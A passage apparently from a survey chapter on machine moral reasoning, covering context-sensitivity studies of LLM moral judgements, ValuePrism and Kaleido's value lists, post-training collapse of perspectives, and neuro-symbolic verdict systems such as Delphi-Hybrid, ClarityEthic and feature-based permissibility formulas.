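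Delta-Rules-of-Thumb used only a few rounds of distillation, and human ratings were still rising at the end. With more rounds, the student would probably drift towards the views of the people whose ratings trained the critic, including their prejudices. It would be hard to notice when improvement had turned into drift, because nobody has correct moral answers to compare the student's with.

### What a rationale explains

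Unlike NormBank's norms, the entries in Delta-Rules-of-Thumb come with reasons, which help a reader judge where else each one applies. For example, setting a fire in dry grass is worse because the fire is likely to burn out of control. From this reason, a reader can infer that a stone fire pit would help but permission from the owner of the field would not.

A rationale can also expose a bad entry. For the context about flaking out on someone who has been harming themselves or others, the rationale is that flaking out prioritises the person's safety. That is hard to believe if the person is harming themselves, though the context looks sensible if one imagines avoiding an abusive friend. A reader who notices this can split the context in two or delete it.

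However, like Kaleido's explanations, the rationale isn't faithful. The prompt specifies whether the context should make the action more or less ethical, and the student generates the context before the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the direction or the context. It also doesn't affect whether the entry stays in the dataset, because the critic's input is only the action, the direction and the context.

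The student model therefore writes a rationale to justify whichever effect it is instructed to produce. The 98.5% rating shows that people found the rationales plausible, but it may overstate how often they did. When workers rated examples for the critic, they judged a rationale only if they had already accepted its context. If the final check worked the same way, the figure excludes rationales attached to bad contexts.

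Rao and colleagues also chose to record only whether a context makes an action better or worse, not whether the action is right or wrong. Lying to protect a vulnerable person may be more acceptable than lying for fun and still be wrong, so a model needs another source for its final judgement.

### How added context moves current models and people

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much added context changes the final judgements of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good cause. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then added three kinds of detail and asked each model about every version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. They also surveyed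 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in how often models and people chose to break the rule.

| Added context | Hostage example | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing him could prevent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams | 10.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
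| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Most reacted more to consequences than to emotion or family ties, while people reacted least to consequences. This difference is suggestive at best, because the margins of error for the three human figures overlap heavily, most respondents were young Europeans, and they were asked to follow their first intuition. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but enabling it for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B made little difference, apart from reducing Qwen's reaction to consequences to 11.6 points.

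A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift its judgements when they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed most often, on 65% of the originals. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts in response to emotional details followed people's more closely than any other model's, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Correlations from 20 dilemmas are imprecise, but they suggest that testing a model only on bare actions could miss important differences. Delta-Rules-of-Thumb could be used to build a better test, since each entry records which way a context should move the judgement.

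Such a test would also need changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, which Sauter and Schirmer didn't include. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests some changes of this kind on four models and 2,939 scenarios. Small edits to the wording flipped 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the background rate of 8.3%. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Current models seem fairly robust to rewording, but their judgements can shift even when the morally relevant facts stay the same.

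Sauter and Schirmer also adjusted Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity directly by adding a direction to its activations. This made the model react more or less strongly to each kind of context, but lowered its scores on standard tests by one to three points. The method is less precise than a written entry. It can make family ties count for less in general, but it doesn't let anyone specify that they should count when visiting a hospital and not when hiring staff.

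Neither method settles which contexts ought to matter. Anybody would expect kidnapped hostages to be terrified, so hearing their screams adds little to the facts. People's judgements still shifted by about ten points when the researchers added emotional details of this kind. A repository that recorded this shift would describe people accurately, but a developer might reasonably not want a model to copy the shift. A written rationale is useful here even if it didn't cause the judgement, because a reader can judge whether the sound of screaming is a good reason to kill someone.

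## ValuePrism and Kaleido: listing the values on each side

Each entry in Delta-Rules-of-Thumb shifts a judgement in one direction and gives one reason, but many real choices have good reasons on both sides. ValuePrism, the dataset Sorensen and colleagues built in 2023, lists the reasons on both sides without deciding between them. It attaches 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 everyday situations. Kaleido, a model trained on it, writes such lists for new situations. GPT-4 wrote all 218,000 entries, so it is unclear whose values they represent.

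### Value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral values, which can conflict "without reducing to a single master value", as *VALUEFLOW* (2026) puts it. A monist, who believes in only one basic value, might think honesty and kindness matter only because both promote happiness, and so settle a conflict between them by working out which option produces more happiness. A pluralist thinks each matters in its own right, so someone who tells a kind lie gives up something of moral value even if the lie was the right choice.

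A value pluralist needn't be a relativist, who thinks no moral system is more correct than another. Political pluralism is also distinct, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), it concerns the institutions that support moral diversity. Sorensen and colleagues take no firm position on these debates. They object on practical grounds that a model that learns from majority labels loses conflicts between values by averaging over them.

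ValuePrism and Kaleido divide moral considerations into three kinds. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or freedom. Rights are claims people have against others or society, such as a claim to be educated or not to be harmed. Duties are obligations people owe to others or society. The kinds overlap; safety, for example, can be a value, a right or the object of a duty.

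### What GPT-4 wrote

The situations came from the public's queries to the Delphi demo. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million and used Flan-T5 to remove those that weren't actions or had nothing to do with morality. They also cut back toxic and sexually explicit material. The remaining situations still reflect what people like to ask a system that makes moral judgments. When the researchers grouped similar situations, by far the largest group was about stealing bread to relieve hunger, with 732 situations. Another 77 were about killing or sparing mosquitoes.

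GPT-4 was given each situation with definitions of the three kinds and told to list every value people might hold, even if some opposed each other. It wrote a short explanation for each entry and labeled its valence "supports", "opposes" or "either". Unlike the prompt for Delta-Rules-of-Thumb, this one allowed GPT-4 to answer that nothing applied. For example, it listed no rights for calling your dad on his birthday. Here are its entries for "robbing for eating".

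| Kind | Supports | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Survival; well-being | Security; justice |
| Rights | Right to food | Right to property |
| Duties | Duty to survive | Duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law |

The dataset cost $1,044, or about half a cent per entry, and has an average of seven entries per situation. Its 97,700 entries for values use only 4,200 distinct names, so a reader can look up "honesty" and see many of the situations for which GPT-4 listed it, and on which side. Sorensen and colleagues followed the method behind ATOMIC-10x, but they don't describe using a critic to remove bad entries from ValuePrism. Filtering happens later, when Kaleido generates a list.

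### One situation through the full system

The main version of Kaleido is a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model that the researchers fine-tuned on four tasks. In the generation task, the model reads a situation and writes a value, right or duty. In the other three, it reads a situation and one such item, then decides whether that item is relevant, labels its valence, or writes an explanation. For the relevance task, the "yes" examples were items GPT-4 had written for that situation, and the "no" examples were items it had written for other situations.

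The full system combines these tasks. One of the published test situations reads "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times".

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate entries, the most probable ones its search can find.
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score, which is the probability it assigns to "relevant" as opposed to "irrelevant".
3. The system goes through the candidates from most to least relevant and drops any below a cutoff. Values, rights and duties each have their own cutoff.
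4. It also drops a candidate whose wording or meaning is too close to an entry of the same kind that it has already kept.
5. Kaleido computes how likely each remaining entry is to support the action, oppose it or do either, and writes an explanation.

The table shows steps 3 and 4 for six candidates. The four that are kept come from the published output, but the scores and the two dropped candidates are invented.

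| Candidate | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value: courtesy | 0.95 | Kept |
| Value: respect for others | 0.92 | Kept |
| Value: being courteous | 0.90 | Dropped as a repeat of courtesy |
| Value: safety | 0.85 | Kept |
| Right: right to safety | 0.80 | Kept, because the system compares it only with other rights |
| Value: economic well-being | 0.05 | Dropped as irrelevant |

The real list had nine entries. Safety and a "duty to express displeasure" supported the honking. The other seven opposed it: courtesy, respect for others, harmony, a duty to be a considerate driver, and rights to safety, to peaceful enjoyment of the road and to freedom from harassment. Safety appears on both sides, once as a value and once as a right.

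Some of the explanations don't fit their labels. Kaleido labels respect for others as opposing the honking, but the explanation is that honking may show respect by expressing concern for people's well-being. It also labels the right to safety as opposing the honking, but the explanation refers to the danger of being cut off, which is a reason to honk. Kaleido's explanations are post hoc, so they aren't guaranteed to match its labels, and the labels are the better guide to what it computed.

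The labels do change with relevant details. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the kiss, but it opposes it if we add that Marco doesn't agree. If we add instead that Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and opposes the kiss.

### Are the lists sound, and are they complete?

A list of moral considerations can fail by including things nobody would care about or by leaving out things people do care about. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define a measure for each:

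$$\text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|} \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}$$

$M$ is the set of views the model lists, and $H$ is the set that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold ten views and the model lists eight, six of which match, validity is 6/8, or 75%, and coverage is 6/10, or 60%. A model can raise its coverage just by listing more views, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

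The evidence for validity is fairly good. Three crowd workers checked GPT-4's entries for about 3,000 situations, and all three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the valence labels. The standard was lenient, because workers could approve an entry they disagreed with if someone else could reasonably hold it.

The workers hardly agreed on which entries were bad, though. Individually, they approved 97% of entries. If the other 3% of ratings had been scattered at random, all three workers would have approved about 91% of entries (0.97³), which matches the actual result. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, barely above chance, although Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Even so, these ratings would be very little help to someone looking for entries to fix in ValuePrism.

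Coverage is harder to establish. The same workers could tick a box and write in any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, and they did so only 0.35% of the time. This figure may be too low, because ticking the box meant extra work. When the researchers asked a second group directly whether they had a perspective the list didn't represent, 30% of the answers were yes. That figure is probably too high, because many people wrote only "Yes" or something vague such as "do what is correct". The true rate is somewhere between 0.35% and 30%, but it isn't known where.

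Both groups also saw GPT-4's list first. Wu and Bodhwani warn that people can't select views they aren't offered, and a plausible list may keep readers from thinking of anything else. A better test would have asked people for their own considerations before showing them the list.

The researchers compared ValuePrism with one independent list, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found matches for 40 of its 41 rights. The exception was protection from interference with privacy, family and home, but one of the paper's sample entries is a "right to privacy", so the search probably missed a match. ValuePrism covers rights in general well, but the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4 mentions the relevant ones in a given situation.

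Naming a consideration is also easier than expressing what people think about it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of invented reviewers, it covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics. A ValuePrism entry headed "safety" could similarly describe only one of the things people mean by safety.

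### The comparison with GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues had people compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. People preferred the 3-billion-parameter version's lists 55.5% of the time overall and 65.1% of the time for completeness. The largest version (11 billion parameters) reached 58.3% and 71.1%, and 92.6% of its valence labels were judged correct, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's.

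Much of Kaleido's advantage probably came from length. Its lists had about eight entries and GPT-4's had seven. When the researchers adjusted the 3-billion-parameter system to write eleven entries, it won 86.1% of the comparisons on completeness, but with five entries it won only 27.4%. GPT-4 might have done better if the prompt had asked for longer lists. The relevance filter also helped. Without it, the system still wrote about eleven entries, but people preferred its lists 51.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the eleven-entry version with the filter.

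This result, too, is about the 2023 version of GPT-4. It still matters that a model small enough for a university to run could produce lists of this quality, because outside researchers can examine and retrain it. ValuePrism is available only for research and by individual request.

### Whose values are in the list?

For the second group, the researchers recruited 613 people in the United States, with particular attention to marginalised groups. These people said whether they personally agreed with 683 entries for 100 situations, and on average they agreed 81% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences in agreement by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education.

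They ran 32 statistical tests, and two were significant at the usual 5% level. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. One or two such results would be expected by chance in 32 tests, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Finding no difference between groups doesn't show that all groups are equally represented, because many of the groups were tiny. The published breakdowns cover 468 people, including two Muslims, three Hindus and eight Native Americans. Even for the 45 conservatives, the average agreement of 80% has a standard error of six percentage points, so a comparison with the 102 liberals would probably have missed a real gap of ten points. The 35 bisexual respondents reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight respondents. That gap could be due to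 chance, since it is one of the largest among dozens of groups, but a study of this size can't rule out a real difference.

Averaging over all the entries can also hide disagreement about particular ones.

| Situation | Entry | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life, even a fugitive's | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
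| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life of innocent civilians | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility: people should earn what they get | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

The researchers picked these entries as the most divisive, and with so few people per entry, some large splits would arise by chance. But the directions of the splits make political sense, and they partly cancel out. In an extreme hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time, another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The model's overall prediction of 50% is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

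A more basic problem is that the study measured whether people accepted what GPT-4 had listed, and most people accept that honesty or safety counts for something. A religious minority could agree with every entry and still find its most important consideration missing. Only the question about missing perspectives addresses this, and people gave the vague answers described above. Sorensen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that everyone is represented, and they call for larger and international studies.

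### From a list to a verdict

The list for "robbing for eating" doesn't settle whether a starving person may rob somebody. ValuePrism records that the right to food supports it and the right to property opposes it, but not how much either counts. A strict pluralist may say that no common scale exists, and Sorensen and colleagues didn't build Kaleido to give verdicts. They did, however, try a simple way of getting one:

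$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

For an action $a$, the system takes each value, right or duty $v$ on Kaleido's list, multiplies its valence $V(v \mid a)$ by its relevance $R(v \mid a)$, and adds up the products. A reader can see what each entry contributes. A user who thinks some value shouldn't count can set its weight to zero, which changes the verdict without retraining.

Kaleido learned relevance by predicting which entries GPT-4 would have listed. Its training data didn't record which values matter more than others, so the relevance score doesn't measure importance. The score is also only a rough measure of what people consider relevant. When 18 people rated each of about 700 entries, the share who thought an entry relevant had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31 with the score, depending on the size of the model.

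The sum also depends on how finely the list divides values. If all nine entries about honking had equal relevance and certain labels, the tally would be seven to two against honking. But courtesy, respect, harmony, considerate driving and peaceful enjoyment of the road are arguably the same complaint, and if they count once, the tally is three to two. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same problem in systems that combine perspectives with equal weights, where splitting one perspective in two increases its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

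When used to make moral judgements, the system did fairly well on some parts of the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as Moral Stories, where it reached 75% accuracy and guessing would score 50%. On Social Chemistry it scored 48%, barely better than always giving the most common answer (47%). An adjustment fitted to the dataset's labels raised its score to 63%. Delphi, which had trained on these judgements, scored 78%. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) avoids weighing competing values by having the user choose one, such as care, and uses Kaleido's valence scores to rate possible answers against it.

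Contrasting values may be more useful as a sign that people will disagree. If a situation has strong considerations on both sides, a person's verdict depends on which ones they put first. Sorensen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly the weighted result is spread over the labels. A result split evenly between "supports" and "opposes" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95 to 5 split has 0.29 bits.

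The researchers tested the idea on MoralChoice, a collection of 687 scenarios labelled clear and 680 labelled ambiguous, and on Social Chemistry's estimates of how many people would agree with a judgement. In both, higher entropy was associated with more ambiguity or controversy, although Kaleido was not trained on either. The result is encouraging but indirect, since Social Chemistry's figures are only guesses and the researchers chose the entropy cutoff that gave the best score. Still, unlike Delphi's verdicts, such a list can show readers that people will probably disagree and which values they may disagree about.

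A system that looks for values on both sides might also produce arguments for something indefensible. To check for this, the researchers described ten plainly bad actions, including genocide, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido listed nothing in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones. The researchers rightly call this evidence limited. Delphi failed when someone added that the genocide creates jobs, and none of the twenty situations included a supposed benefit of that kind.

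### Does post-training narrow what a model can express?

ValuePrism depends on GPT-4's ability to describe views it wouldn't give as its own answer. Recent work suggests that post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining, can weaken this ability.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately trained separate copies of each model they tested towards each side of six cultural disagreements. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to fix a travel itinerary in advance or leave it open. After training, they asked new questions in three ways: with no instruction, with an instruction to answer from a stated perspective, and with a request to identify which answer fits that perspective. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. In the second and third rows, a question counts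 as correct only if the model got both perspectives right.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra training on identifying perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side with no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed either perspective when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identified the answer that fits each perspective | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse". A developer might want a firm default, but the second row is more worrying, because the model no longer gave the other side's answer even when asked. In most of these failures, the model also didn't recognise which answer the other side would give, so refusal explains only a small part of them.

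The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view, scores for the untrained side fell from 6.3 to 5.1. The models could still argue for a position they no longer picked when given two options. The training was deliberately far more one-sided than any company's, so these figures don't describe commercial models.

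Some disagreement in the training data didn't prevent the collapse. In one version, a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side. The reward model still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and under the strongest training pressure Llama chose the majority side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, it did so 70% of the time. A model's default answers can therefore almost entirely omit a view that a sizeable minority of the training labels support.

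Evidence also comes from released models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers from a few earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Their remedy is to train a pretrained model on many datasets where several answers are legitimate. The resulting models usually matched the pretrained ones at adapting to examples, and often came closer to the spread of human answers.

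None of these experiments tested GPT-4's ability to list values, and its prompt asked for opposing values, which should counteract any default toward a narrow range. But if post-training had made some outlook hard for GPT-4 to express, ValuePrism would lack entries reflecting it, and Kaleido would learn only from the rest. The recovery in the last column of the table is more hopeful, because it came from training on questions about which answer fits a stated perspective. ValuePrism's "supports" and "opposes" labels could supply similar questions, though Dierking and colleagues didn't try this.

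## Systems that compute a verdict from written norms

Kaleido's weighted sum lets a user change a verdict by reweighting a value. Other systems make written norms, or readable features of a situation, part of the calculation from the start. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic if neural networks supply some of the inputs and explicit rules or formulas combine them. An edit provably changes a verdict when anyone can work out its effect by arithmetic or logic. With an ordinary neural network, one can only make the edit and see what happens. The systems differ greatly in whether an edit's effect can be worked out this way. ClarityEthic, for example, generates norms for every action but doesn't use them in its verdict.

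### Delphi-Hybrid

Delphi classified genocide as acceptable if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi-Hybrid to catch such mistakes by comparing Delphi's verdict on a situation with its verdicts on related situations and with written moral rules.

The rules come from Bernard Gert, a philosopher who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. His ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving others of freedom, depriving them of pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and require keeping promises, obeying the law and doing one's duty. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse Gert's theory and point out that other rules could replace his.

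One of their worked examples is "shooting a bear to save your child".

1. A parser splits the event at words such as "if", "because" and "by". Here the main event is "shooting a bear" and the secondary event is "save your child".
2. GPT-3 paraphrases the whole event, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters discard any paraphrase that differs too much in length, changes who does what to whom, or doesn't mean the same as the original.
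3. Delphi judges the original event, the paraphrases and the parts.
4. COMET, the commonsense model trained on ATOMIC, writes five inferences for each of 11 relations. For the bear, they include that the person wanted "to protect yourself" and needed "to have a gun".
5. A program counts words in these inferences that are linked to Gert's rules, and hand-written conditions turn the counts into judgements. Under one condition, an event is probably neutral if its inferences point more strongly to "protect consciousness" than to killing, because saving lives may justify a killing.
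6. Each judgement from Delphi or the rules becomes a node in a "moral constraint graph", labelled negative, neutral or positive. A line joins two nodes if their labels are logically inconsistent, for example if two nodes about the same moral concept have different labels.

In the published graph, Delphi labeled "save your child" positive, the paraphrase neutral, and both "shooting a bear" and the whole event negative. Four of the five rule nodes were neutral and one was negative. The researchers had implemented the rule against killing in two ways, and the two versions gave different results. The final verdict was neutral.

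To get from the graph to a verdict, the system decides which nodes to keep. This is a maximum-satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, in which a solver looks for the choice that satisfies as many conditions as possible:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i} w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} x_{ij} \qquad \text{where} \quad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

The variable $x_i$ is 1 if the solver keeps node $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the node's weight, and $E$ is the set of inconsistent pairs. For each pair, $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one of the two nodes. The objective adds $w_i$ for each node the solver keeps and 1 for each conflict it resolves. Delphi's judgements on the original event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while all the rule nodes and Delphi's judgements on the parts have a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well on development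 data. The verdict is a majority vote among the remaining nodes.

Here is a small illustrative graph for the genocide example. It uses the published weights, but the nodes, labels and conflicts are invented.

| Node | Label | Weight | In conflict with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delphi on "performing genocide if it creates jobs" | Positive | 3 | C, D, E, F |
| B. Delphi on "it creates jobs" | Positive | 1 | – |
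| C. Delphi on "performing genocide" | Negative | 1 | A |
| D. Rule against killing, applied to the whole event | Negative | 1 | A |
| E. Rule against killing, applied to the main part | Negative | 1 | A |
| F. Rule against causing pain | Negative | 1 | A |

The solver compares selections such as these:

| Selection | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every node | 8 | 0 | 8 |
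| Drop A | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Drop C, D, E and F | 4 | 4 | 8 |

No other selection reaches 9, so the solver drops Delphi's approval of the whole event. Of the remaining nodes, four count against the genocide and one counts for it.

If a user deletes both versions of the rule against killing, dropping A scores 5, while several selections that keep A score 6. Delphi's approval therefore remains, and the vote is either tied or favourable. Readers can check this by hand, so deleting a rule provably changes the result in this graph. Deleting only the rule against causing pain would leave many selections tied at 7, some with a negative majority and some with a positive one, and the verdict would depend on which one the solver returned.

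The example also shows that the rules, which Jiang and colleagues call top-down constraints, are weak, because the solver loses only one point for breaking one. When Delphi misjudges the whole event, at least four nodes of weight 1 have to contradict Delphi's verdict to force the solver to drop it, and more if Delphi makes the same mistake about the paraphrases.

A reader can read COMET's inferences, see which words triggered a rule, and follow the verdict from the labels onwards. But the paraphrases, the inferences and Delphi's judgements still come from neural networks. If Delphi rated "performing genocide" as acceptable, the graph would show that rating but not the reason for it. A rule also works only if COMET's inferences contain the right words. If the inferences about telling a friend that a bad haircut looks good are all about kindness, the rule against deceiving may not apply.

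Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public demo, and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. Five people judged each difficult query, and the majority answer counted as correct. Jiang and colleagues consider this a good trade for a more interpretable system. But the gain is modest, and the test favoured Delphi-Hybrid because the queries were chosen to be difficult for Delphi. A system that sometimes overruled Delphi therefore had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to change. The result also doesn't show how much the rules contributed, since comparing Delphi's verdicts on several paraphrases might fix some errors without any rules.

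The published examples don't settle this either. In the graph for "mass genocide for greater good", every judgement shown is negative except Delphi's positive judgement of "achieve a greater good". In the bear graph, five of the nine nodes are neutral. A majority vote over all the nodes would have given the same verdict in both cases, without a solver.

Jiang and colleagues present the system as a step towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements correct each other. In the system, they do so only within a single case. A rule that the solver drops returns unchanged in the next case, and so does Delphi's mistaken tendency. A person still has to make any lasting revision, but at least has a written rule to revise.

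### ClarityEthic

ClarityEthic generates one norm in favour of an action and another against it. In an example from *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a woman stays silent about a crime. The norm in favour of her silence is "It is bad to be a snitch" and the norm against it is "It is good to speak up against crimes."

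The system consists of three models, each a version of Google's T5 with 770 million parameters. The first takes an action and an instruction to support or oppose it, then writes a rationale for that position. The second condenses a rationale into a one-sentence norm. The third, the valence scorer, predicts whether people would support or oppose the action.

Much of the training data comes from Moral Stories, which contains no rationales, so Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT write them. This is also symbolic knowledge distillation, but they describe no critic to remove bad rationales. They rely on further training with the human-written norms to limit the effect of bad rationales, and they had three people check 50 rationales for offensive content.

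The researchers then trained the two text-writing models on contrasting pairs. In one story, Robert hires the most qualified candidate, who happens to be overweight. In the alternative, he rejects a qualified applicant because she is overweight. The actions are opposites, but the same norm, "You shouldn't judge others by their weight", applies to both. A third action comes from a story about something else, such as Jane shooing a bear away without hurting it. Training adjusts the models so that the norms they write for Robert's two actions become more alike, and less like the norm for Jane's. In simplified notation, the loss is:

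$$L = \max(d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{different}} + \alpha,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance in meaning between the two norms for Robert, and $d_{\text{different}}$ is the distance between one of them and Jane's norm. With a margin $\alpha$ of 0.3 and invented distances of 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. The loss reaches zero once $d_{\text{different}}$ exceeds $d_{\text{same}}$ by at least 0.3.

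The contrasting pairs made the norms more specific. When Jack calls 911 about a burning house, the full system writes "It's good to call the police if someone is in danger." Without the pairs, it writes "It's good to help out your neighbors." Fifteen graduate students rated the full system's norms from 1 to 3. The norms averaged 2.42 for plausibility and 2.28 for relevance, compared with 2.50 and 2.08 for GPT-4o's.

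An earlier version, described in *ClarityEthic* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used the norms to settle doubtful cases. The scorer first judged the action alone, and that judgment became the verdict if its confidence was high enough. Otherwise, the scorer judged the action twice more, once with each norm, and the side with the higher score became the verdict. This version correctly judged 84.5% of actions from Moral Stories.

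In the 2025 version, the verdict depends only on the action. The system still generates norms and rationales, but only as explanations. Sun and colleagues also tested a scorer that uses them.

| System | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| T5 trained on actions only | 80.6% | 70.5% |
| ClarityEthic, judging from the action alone | 83.8% | 76.1% |
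| ClarityEthic, also using its generated norms | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| ClarityEthic, also using its generated rationales | 78.0% | 73.7% |

The ETHICS figures cover three of that benchmark's five parts: justice, deontology and virtue. Comparing the second and third rows shows that training a scorer on norms and rationales alongside the actions made it better at judging actions without them. But including the generated text when the scorer made its judgements lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, by as much as ten points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the scorer had learned particular phrasings without fully understanding the moral context.

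Some of the norms also contain very little information. For ETHICS, the researchers used short references to each moral concept in place of norms. In one published case, about a stay-at-home mother who expects her husband to take care of the children, the norm for each side is "Refer to the deontology", which is not enough to decide the case.

Better norms might help more. Emelin and colleagues' classifier improved when given a norm, but someone had already picked the relevant one for that test. ClarityEthic has to write a norm for each side and then choose between them, which is much closer to the problem people face.

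A person can read every sentence ClarityEthic produces but cannot follow how one leads to the next, because all three steps are neural. In the 2025 version, the scorer never receives the norm, so editing it cannot change the verdict. In the 2024 version, an edit can change the verdict only when the scorer is unsure about the action, and one has to run the model to find out whether it does.

The system in *Social Norms-Grounded Machine Ethics in Complex Narrative Situation* (Shen, Geng and Jiang, 2022) generates several norms for each sentence of a story and scores how relevant each norm is. If someone punches a friend who stole from him, the norms might include "It's bad to punch others", "It's bad to betray a friend" and "It's okay to want to take revenge". A neural network then blends the norms into its internal representation of the story, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.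 On long anecdotes about real life, this raised the score from about 30 to 37 out of 100, where people score 49. On very short dilemmas, it added only 0.3 points. Unlike the norms in ClarityEthic's final version, these norms affect the verdict, and readers can see the relevance scores. But no written rule determines what the blended norms imply together, so readers can again find out the effect of an edit only by trial and error.

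### Computing permissibility from features

A language model can also read a situation and fill in a few facts, then leave the judgement to a formula. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tried this in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* on 148 scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule, possibly with a good excuse. The rules forbid cutting in line, damaging other people's property, and cannonballing into a summer camp's pool, where the splashes could ruin children's artwork nearby.

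In one scenario, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house. GPT-4 reads the text and estimates how much the stranger is offering and what it would cost to repair the damage. A formula from earlier psychological research then predicts how acceptable people will find Hank's action:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\text{offer} - \beta \cdot \text{damage})}}$$

The number β sets how heavily the damage counts against the offer, and γ sets how sharply judgements change as the balance shifts. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2, γ is 1, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. If the windows cost $800, an offer of $1,000 gives 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, and $p$ is about 35%. Raising the offer to $3,000 gives 1.4, and $p$ rises to about 80%.

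As long as β and γ are positive, a larger offer always makes the act more acceptable and more damage always makes it less so. A person can therefore prove what changing a feature's value or weight will do. Only the step that extracts features from the text is neural, and if GPT-4 extracts the wrong figure for the repair bill, the user can correct it and recalculate.

The drawback is that the verdict can depend only on what the formula includes. In some scenarios the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. GPT-4 listed this as an important feature when the researchers asked it to suggest some, but the formula has no separate term for threats. Each rule also needs its own formula, and none existed for cannonballing, so the researchers fitted a regression to people's answers instead.

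Kwon and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, GPT-4 chose the features and a regression set their weights. The second used features from psychologists, and the third also used psychologists' formulas where they existed. F1 measures how correct each system's yes-or-no answers were, and the last column gives the average error in the predicted share of people who found the act acceptable.

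| System | F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judging directly | 83.2 | 29 points |
| GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 10 points |
| Psychologists' features, regression | 84.3 | 10 points |
| Psychologists' features and formulas | 84.3 | 11 points |
| People's estimates of the features, psychologists' formulas | 88.3 | 8 points |

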